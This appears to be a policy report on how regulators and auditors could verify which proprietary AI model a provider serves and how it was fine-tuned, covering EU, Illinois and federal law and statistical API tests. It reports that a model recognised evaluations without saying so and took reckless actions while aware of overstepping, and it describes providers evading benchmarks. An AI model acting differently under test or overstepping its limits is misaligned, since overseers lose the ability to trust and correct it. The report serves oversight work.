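# Requiring verifiable inference and fine-tuning for proprietary frontier AI models

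## What outsiders cannot check about a hosted AI model

Verifiable inference means running an AI model so that someone other than its operator can check which model produced a given answer. Verifiable fine-tuning means training a model so that an outsider can check whether it went through the training its operator declared. Neither is routine for the most capable ("frontier") models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on servers they control, sell access over the internet and guard the models as trade secrets. Customers send text and get text back, and they, like auditors and regulators, depend largely on the company's own account of what happens in between. The company that trains or hosts such a model and serves it to others is its provider (US state laws say "developer").

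### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. The largest version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published, has 405 billion weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of some text, measuring the error and adjusting the numbers slightly. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, so providers of proprietary models keep the file secret.

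Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The program splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question, so a customer can learn very little from one odd answer.

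Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It may change all the weights, or add a small set of new weights and leave the originals unchanged. Providers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to make them refuse dangerous requests. Some have also sold fine-tuning to customers who want a model adapted to their own documents.

### One request and one fine-tuning job

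A hospital might pay for a model by name and ask it to summarise a patient's notes. Later, the hospital might submit a few thousand old summaries so the provider can fine-tune a version for it.

| Step | What the hospital sees | What only the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | A name and a price | Which weights stand behind the name that day |
| Sending the notes | Its own text and settings | Instructions that the provider adds, and filters that screen the request |
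| Routing | Nothing | Which group of servers, type of chip and software version takes the request |
| Computing | A delay | The weights, the precision of the arithmetic, the full set of probabilities |
| Receiving the summary | Text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens | Whether another model wrote it |
| Submitting a fine-tuning job | Its own examples and chosen settings | The starting weights, and which examples the training run used |
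| Training | Status messages | Every change to the weights |
| Using the tuned model | A new model name, then text | The tuned weights, and whether they produced the text |

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied model substitution, a problem in the upper half of this table in which the provider serves a different or altered model from the one it names. The replacement may be a smaller sibling, a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, a fine-tuned variant or another developer's model. The provider may do this for financial reasons or because the right servers are busy. Surveys of commercial endpoints have found altered models in service. A provider can also substitute the model on only some requests, which no single response will reveal (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Outside auditors typically get the same fixed interface as the hospital and have to check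 after the fact, with no control over the provider's logging (*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, 2026).

Fine-tuning is, if anything, harder for outsiders to check than inference. According to *Fine Tuning*, OpenAI's technical reference for its service, a customer can set the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment), a multiplier on the size of the adjustments and the number of passes through the data. The customer can then retrieve a job record, a list of events and the names of saved intermediate versions. None of this is evidence that the provider carried out the training as ordered. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest provider could exploit this by making fewer passes than agreed, returning the untouched base model, or planting hidden behaviour in the tuned one.

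OpenAI is scaling back this kind of service. Under the schedule in its *Deprecations*, existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, although models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Providers will still fine-tune their own models, and no customer supplies the data for that work or sees even a job record. That makes providers' own fine-tuning the harder case for a regulator, and probably the more important one.

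### Four parties and what each keeps secret

The provider's most important secret is the model's weights, followed by its training data and methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. They conclude that publication alone cannot show whether a provider's claims are true, and that independent auditors need secure access to non-public information.

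The customer wants to protect its prompts, the answers and any training examples it submits. For the hospital, these are medical records. An audit scheme that stored every conversation for later inspection would make the model easier to check but could expose those records.

The auditor, who checks the provider's claims on behalf of others, must also keep some information from the provider. A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. Spot checks of recorded work also depend on the provider not knowing in advance what will be checked. In the scheme that Jin and colleagues propose, the provider must hand over its records before it can learn which parts the client will examine.

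The regulator sets the requirement and can enforce it with legal powers that vary by jurisdiction. It has less to hide from the public, but it would have reason to protect the timing of inspections, tips from employees and the confidential filings of competing providers.

These interests conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues observe that an honest provider currently has no good way to prove its honesty without giving away its weights. Such a provider would therefore benefit from evidence that outsiders can check. An audit earns more confidence the less it relies on the provider's word. Brundage and colleagues grade that confidence on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, they can rule out material deception. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not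 yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

### Identity, process and completeness

The statement that a provider is running the model it claims to run can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

An identity claim concerns an answer: this text came from the registered model. Cai and colleagues put a statistical version of it into symbols. Write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the service does. The provider is honest if

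P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that the auditor might draw.

A claim about the service in general is weaker than a claim about a particular answer. If the provider uses the right model for a share p of requests and a substitute for the rest, an outsider sees outputs drawn from the mixture p · P_spec + (1 − p) · P_alt, where P_spec and P_alt are the output distributions of the right model and the substitute. As p approaches 1, the mixture becomes very hard to distinguish from P_spec, but a particular request, such as one containing a hospital's patient notes, may still have gone to the substitute.

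A process claim is a claim that the provider trained or fine-tuned the model in the declared way. In Jin and colleagues' version, the client starts from a base model whose fingerprint it already trusts, a known dataset and agreed settings, and asks whether the stated number of training steps produces the delivered model. Either this claim or the identity claim can be true without the other. A provider can serve exactly the model it registered after training it on undisclosed data, or it can carry out a fine-tuning job faithfully and then answer requests with a different model.

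The completeness claim is that the provider declared every relevant run. Evidence about declared runs does little to support it, because a provider could prove how it produced every answer it sold and still run a secret model in-house. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, partly because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

### When the tested model is not the served model

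A safety evaluation measures one particular system. If the provider then serves a different one, the result is at best a reasonable guess about the new system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two products with the same weights. Fable 5, for general release, has extra filters that pass certain biology and cybersecurity requests to an older model. Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. An auditor who confirmed only the weights could not tell the two apart, even though this difference is why they are sold separately. Anthropic also ran some tests on earlier versions. For expert probing of biological and chemical risks, it used an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards. It did not compare this snapshot directly with the final model, but wrote that it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.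 This is a sensible way to test, and Anthropic disclosed it, but outsiders have to trust that the capabilities are similar.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October under the same name. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on the harder version of a health benchmark fell from 27.2 to 22.8. An audit from the middle of October would have been out of date in about two weeks. Any claim about which model is being served therefore has to name the version, along with the filters and added instructions around it.

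### Departures without bad faith

The best-documented case of this problem involves ordinary engineering faults rather than fraud. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks in August and September of that year.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding product Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong servers, so the fault affected some customers repeatedly while others noticed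 nothing. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud, so an auditor testing there would probably have missed the fault.

Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, caused by a compiler (software that translates a program for a particular chip), sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the decline that users were reporting. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read conversations, slowed the diagnosis further. The company also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but no outsider could check it or the rest of the company's explanation.

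In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three problems above the inference layer. The default for how long the model reasons had been lowered, a bug repeatedly discarded its earlier reasoning, and an added instruction told it to be brief. The inference layer itself was unaffected, so evidence that the right weights had computed each answer would have been accurate even though customers were getting a worse product.

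Providers also change models deliberately. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give weakened help with building frontier AI and that users would not see when this happened. Customers knew of the policy only because of this disclosure. The original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved, listed prompt changes, interventions in the model's internal activity and a small set of fine-tuned weights as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised after protests and made the restriction visible.

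### Commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

One way to get evidence is to compare answers statistically. Another is recomputation, in which an auditor reruns part of a recorded computation and compares the results. The auditor accepts small differences (the numerical tolerance) because rounding varies across hardware. Stronger evidence mostly builds on three cryptographic tools.

**A hash commitment** lets a provider commit to a file without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string. If a provider publishes the hash of its weights in March and an inspector gets a different string from the file in September, the file has changed. The string reveals nothing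 useful about a file too large to guess. Anyone could recover a short secret like "hello" by hashing every word in a dictionary, so short secrets are combined with a random number before hashing. A matching hash does not show that the provider's servers used that file to answer any user's request.

**Attestation** is evidence about what a machine loaded. Suppose users have read the code of a program that adds two numbers, and they know its hash. The operator loads the program into a secure enclave, an area of a processor that the operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program, then signs the hash and a random number the user has just sent, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the operator had loaded a program that secretly adds one to every sum, the hash would differ. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old signature. The user still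 has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

**A zero-knowledge proof** shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. In a simplified example, a model has two secret weights, 3 and 5, and answers the question (2, 4) with 3×2 + 5×4 = 26. The provider has already published the remainders of 2³ and 2⁵ after division by 101, which are 8 and 32. The customer calculates 8² × 32⁴, which leaves the remainder 20. The answer 26 passes because 2²⁶ also leaves 20, since the exponents add up in the same way. The false answer 27 would fail because 2²⁷ leaves 40. The customer has checked the sum without learning either weight from the check. With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trial and error, so real systems use enormous numbers and add randomness. They also have to cover far more complicated arithmetic.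 Even then, a proof cannot hide what the answers themselves reveal, so a customer who asked about (1, 0) would receive the first weight.

### Correct computation and safe behaviour

A proof that a provider computed an answer correctly does not show that the answer is safe. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware of overstepping. Each of those actions could have come with a valid proof of correct computation. Similarly, attestation during the compiler fault of 2025 would have correctly confirmed that the faulty software was running.

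Jin and colleagues note that behavioural tests cover known kinds of threat and cannot establish how a provider trained a model or whether the served model is the expected one. A regulator who cares about safety therefore needs both behavioural tests and evidence of the model's identity, which ties the test results to the system the public uses. Even then, the results are a poor guide to what a model does in use if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Checks on the computation cannot detect this, because the weights are the same and the arithmetic is correct in testing and in use. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 recognised at significant rates that it was under evaluation, and did not always say so.

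## What regulators and auditors can already demand by law

European Union law lets its regulator examine a proprietary model's weights and the servers that run it, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Neither law expressly requires a provider to keep the evidence needed to check, months later, which model answered a given request. If a provider sent some customers' requests to a cheaper model in August, a regulator inspecting in October might still find the right weights on every server. Only records from August could reveal the substitution, and the provider may have had no obligation to make them.

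### EU documentation and information requests

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement with fines began on 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

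The most relevant standing duty is documentation. A provider must describe the model's architecture, training process, data and computing resources, keep the description up to date throughout the model's life, and give it to the AI Office on request. This description covers much of what a process claim covers, but the provider writes it, so on its own it is about as reliable as the provider's word. The Commission's list of documentation duties does not include a record of which model answered each request.

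A regulator who doubts the documentation would start with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission to ask for the documentation or for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

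Under this wording, the Commission could ask which weights a provider served under a product name between two dates, or request the routing logs for a particular week. If the provider kept no such logs, it could truthfully say so, and Article 91 contains no penalty for not having created them.

### From documents to the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The office may do so to assess compliance when the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground applies only to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). In both cases the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board.

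Model substitution is not itself a ground, so a regulator would have to connect it to one of these two, for example by arguing that the documentation describes a different model from the one in service, or that the provider's risk assessment covered weights the public does not use. That argument seems reasonable for a dangerous model and weaker for a provider that quietly serves a cheaper but harmless substitute.

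Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' software sends requests, and through other technical means "including source code". It does not mention weights. The Commission filled that gap in July 2026 with detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. Under Article 2 of the regulation, access may include:

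- the weights and the source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, and may set minimum speeds so that evaluators can run enough tests. The provider must remove technical obstacles that materially impede the evaluation. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, which is the main limit on the Commission. An official who wants the weights should therefore be able to explain why answers from the API would not be enough.

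Article 2 also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes it harder for a provider to learn what the evaluators are testing and prepare for it. Benchmark evasion remains possible because it requires no logs.

Switching off logs can also make it harder for an auditor to recompute an answer, which requires the prompt, the settings and details such as the random numbers used to choose each token. The evaluators can record the prompt and settings themselves, but the random numbers normally exist only on the provider's side. Unless the Commission asks for them specifically, its own test requests could become the ones it is least able to recompute.

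Article 14(4) covers information that a provider shares in real time or near real time. The Commission sets the method and duration of this sharing after inviting the provider to propose other methods. A live feed of routing records would be much closer to standing evidence than a single inspection. But the article governs only how information reaches the Commission. The obligation to supply it would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly an Article 91 request.

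### Who may inspect, and what refusal costs

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally chooses them through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later appointments. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, previous appointments to conduct its evaluations, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the preceding 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. That leaves some room to appoint qualified people who have worked for a provider, as many have, but it also gives providers something to argue about. A provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. Experts must keep what they see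 confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss them if they fail to protect business secrets.

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently denies access to a model, ignores a request for information or supplies a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

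In urgent cases, the European Commission's regulation allows it to impose interim measures without waiting for a full procedure. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers, and the measures can include an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence supports one at first sight. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It can act on conduct up to five years old, and longer if its investigation interrupts that period, but these provisions do not require providers to keep inference records for five years.

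### The annual audit in Illinois

In Illinois, a private auditor hired by the provider carries out the inspection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the definition depends on training, a cloud company that only hosts another developer's model has no audit duty for it, even though substitution or a routing fault could happen on its servers.

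From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies, it must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

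The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removal of material, and may require the auditor to work on its premises.

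The standard is "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied". Those phrases come from mature professions, but model auditing does not yet have settled standards. For now, an auditor could probably meet the wording by reading documents and interviewing staff, which is close to AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed. A more ambitious auditor could argue that technical evidence is "reasonably necessary", particularly to confirm that the developer deployed the model described in the risk assessment.

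Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Act gives these officials access to the report on request, also with redactions. The state could therefore learn that an auditor was satisfied without seeing the technical evidence behind that conclusion. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

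The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. The Act penalises a developer that fails to get the audit, but it does not list obstruction of the auditor as a separate violation. To penalise obstruction, the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without proper access is not the audit the Act requires. These penalties are small for a company that spends billions on its models, and damage to its reputation may well be the stronger incentive.

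### California and New York

Illinois built on two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds much the same structure in all three: published frameworks, reports on new models, notification of serious incidents and financial penalties. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership and business information with a state agency. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

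*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the California law legally binds companies to their own published commitments but criticises it for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state Attorney General. These are poorly suited to detecting model substitution, because few employees may know about it and customers cannot see it.

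In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view. They describe SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. They recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They also expect early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, to shape the state's approach for years.

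The two assessments are compatible, because a state can have authority to question a company's claims and still lack a routine way to find out which ones to question. The level of detail in the frameworks probably matters most for verifiable inference, since California enforces what a developer has promised. An investigator would have almost nothing to check in a promise to "maintain appropriate controls over deployed models", but could give a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer had kept a promise to serve only weights whose hash appears in a register.

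### The federal proposals

No federal law yet requires comparable audits, but Congress has a detailed proposal, which began in June 2026 as a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one to verify their compliance and assess their risk measures. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating model development.

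The sponsors introduced a revised version in July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would move licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and would reserve the licensed verifiers for "very large" developers. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Somewhat smaller companies would face an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

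The bill's access rules are stronger than the Illinois ones in several ways. A verifier could demand access to "systems" and personnel as well as materials and records. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security restrictions. The verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access and would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could see the unredacted report and supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

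Section 9 may matter most to a state official drafting a verifiability rule. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party auditing, attestation and verification related to catastrophic risk. It expressly covers duties to give an outside assessor access to weights or training data. It is debatable whether existing Illinois duties would count as "new". States could still set conditions for AI systems they buy or use themselves, so a state hospital system could require verifiable inference in its contracts.

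### When fine-tuning creates new duties

A fine-tuned model differs from the one its provider documented and tested, but the law often treats the two as the same model. In the EU, this depends partly on who did the fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the question, and the Commission's FAQ explains that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The modification must have used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only its changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

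Often the modifier does not know how much computing power the original took. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, it should then use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The hospital in the earlier example would come nowhere near this. Suppose it submitted 3,000 summaries of 1,000 tokens each and the provider passed through them three times, adjusting a model with 405 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

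6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 150,000 times that amount. Yet such a small job can remove a model's refusals, so computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion" and that other factors could make a change significant. This leaves the Commission some room to act on a small but dangerous modification. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not settle whether several smaller modifications are counted together.

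The threshold does not apply when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, which is also the fine-tuning outsiders know least about. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat this fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle, so no amount of it produces a new model. The provider must update its documentation but does not have to start again.

The American laws use a different trigger. In Illinois, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The Act leaves each developer to describe in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so whether an update like October's change to GPT-6 Luna qualifies would depend on what OpenAI had written. Fine-tuning counts towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁶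 operations, but the wording does not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the original training.

Under the FRONTIER bill, the Under Secretary, rather than developers, would set the criteria for a substantial modification within 180 days. The bill's examples include a new fine-tuning capability and the release of weights. An emergency order suspending a dangerous model would, unless it provided otherwise, extend to versions that anyone bound by the order had made by fine-tuning the model, rounding its weights or merging them with another model's. It would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. Enforcing such an order would require evidence of where a model came from, and the bill does not specify what that evidence should be.

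### Commitments, attestation and recomputation under each law

The EU provisions, the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER bill do not expressly require hash commitments, chip-signed attestation or recomputation, and neither do the duties that the Future of Privacy Forum lists for California and New York. Anyone who wants this evidence would have to argue that general wording covers it, and a provider could contest most of the interpretations below.

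| Law | Hash commitment to the weights | Attestation by a chip | Recomputation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 | Good case, on request | Arguable if the servers already support it | Good case for the Commission's own tests; customers' requests only if logs exist |
| Illinois | Arguable, as evidence of security controls | Weak case | Arguable, probably on the developer's premises |
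| California | Only if the developer has promised it | Only if promised | Only if promised |
| New York | If promised, or possibly through state rules | Same | Same |
| FRONTIER bill | Good case through federal rules or a verifier's approved methods | Same | Good case, since officials could order a verifier to reproduce findings |

A hash is the easiest of these to obtain, because the provider can produce one with little effort. The Commission could request one as "additional information", and an Illinois auditor could ask for one when checking how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, a subject every framework must cover. But a hash supplied in October can only show whether the weights have changed since October, so a regulator who expects to need one should ask early.

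Attestation is harder to demand because the provider must set up suitable hardware and software before the chip can sign anything. The Commission might argue that opaque servers are a technical constraint that impedes its evaluation. The provider would answer that Article 2 lets the Commission inspect existing systems but does not require the provider to rebuild them. The provider's argument seems stronger, at least where the Commission can inspect the servers directly.

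Whether regulators and auditors can use recomputation depends partly on how the law words their access rights. The EU regulation names weights and hosting infrastructure, so the Commission could rerun its own prompts on a copy it had examined. Illinois law entitles the auditor to "materials", which may or may not include a working system, and lets the developer forbid copying. The FRONTIER bill adds "systems" to materials and would let a verifier propose its own technologies and methods when applying for a licence. If the Under Secretary approved a plan that included recomputation, the verifier could lose its licence for not following it.

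A provider can also create a binding duty for itself. If an Illinois developer wrote in its framework that it would publish a hash of every deployed model and retain enough data to recompute a sample of answers, the annual auditor would have to check that it did, and the state could penalise the developer if it did not. In the EU, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding under Article 93(3) of the AI Act. Either route could produce standing evidence under existing law, but only if the provider volunteers.

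## Testing a served model through its public interface

An auditor with no access to a provider's servers can test a served model by opening an account, sending prompts and analysing the answers. This requires neither the provider's permission nor stored logs, and a test often costs less than a dollar. The result is statistical evidence about the service as a whole, not about a particular answer, and it does not establish a process claim or a completeness claim.

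### A two-sample test with numbers

Most of these methods are two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of a model (the reference) and wants to know whether a service runs that model.

1. The auditor asks both for a random number between 1 and 10, ten times each. Language models are poor at randomness and have favourite numbers. The reference answers 7 eight times and 3 twice, while the service answers 7 three times and 3 seven times.
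2. The auditor needs a statistic, ideally chosen before seeing any answers. Here it is the difference in the share of sevens, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
3. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test may accuse an honest service. A common choice is 5%.
4. If one model wrote all 20 answers, it would not matter which pile each answer came from. The auditor therefore pools them and works out how often a random split into two tens gives a difference of at least 0.5. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 12,892 do, or 7.0%. That is above 5%, so the auditor cannot reject the provider's claim.

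With 20 answers from each side and the same shares, the figure drops to about 0.4%, so the auditor would reject the claim. Passing a small test is therefore weak evidence that no substitution occurred. An auditor also needs to know the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real substitution.

The test quickly loses power when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If a tenth of requests go to the other model, the expected share of sevens falls from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. By the usual approximation, detecting this four times out of five takes about 1,100 answers from each side, compared with about a dozen for full substitution.

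### The Llama survey of 2024

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the same logic to longer text. Their reference was the set of Llama weights that Meta had published. In the main experiment, they asked for continuations of 25 Wikipedia excerpts, up to 50 tokens long, and collected an average of ten answers per excerpt from each side. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counted the matches:

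D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

If the same model wrote both sets, D should be close to zero. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or watermarked output.

In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing" audited 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one model, across nine companies. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were large. Measured by the statistical distance between outputs, Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The survey is more than two years old and covers only models with public weights, so it is better evidence that undisclosed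 changes happen than of how common they are today.

### Single-token fingerprints

An auditor can use one-word answers to check which model a service is running. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and normally collected 30 answers per model for each of the 40 combinations of task and language. The frequencies of those answers form the model's fingerprint, and the auditor accepts a claimed identity if the service's fingerprint is close enough to one from a trusted deployment of that model.

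With all 40 combinations, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Using only eight combinations, or about 120 requests, raised the rate to 10.6%. The whole census cost $34.44.

A test with a 7.3% error rate is useful for screening but is a poor basis for accusations. If 5 of 100 endpoints were substituted, an auditor would expect to catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the others. The substitute models in the experiment were also drawn from the whole census, so the test would probably do worse when the substitute is closely related to the claimed model.

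Bruckner excluded models that always reason privately before they answer, because their first visible word is not sampled directly from the model. This exclusion is a serious gap for a regulator, since many of the strongest proprietary models work this way.

### Catching substitution of some requests

If a provider uses a different model for a tenth of its requests, the average answer barely changes, so the better methods look for individual answers that the claimed model would rarely give.

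In *API-TAIL*, the auditor runs the claimed model's weights locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For a whole answer, the score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Answers from the claimed model usually score near zero. The auditor first finds the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, the auditor repeats this procedure on text from the real model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and takes the strictest result. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

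The researchers tested the method on 26 honest endpoints serving two models with public weights. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The method struggles to detect the previous release of the same model. When that release came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the method caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it handled a quarter of the requests. A provider probably has an older release ready to run, so this failure matters more than the averages suggest.

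Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, a method that needs a trusted endpoint but no weights. The auditor requests random digits and strings, then counts "tells", which are answers unusual for the reference. A preliminary run on known models sets the number of requests before the auditor contacts the suspect service. If tells make up a share a of the reference's answers, q of the substitute's and f of the service's, the estimated share of substituted requests is

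(f − a) / (q − a).

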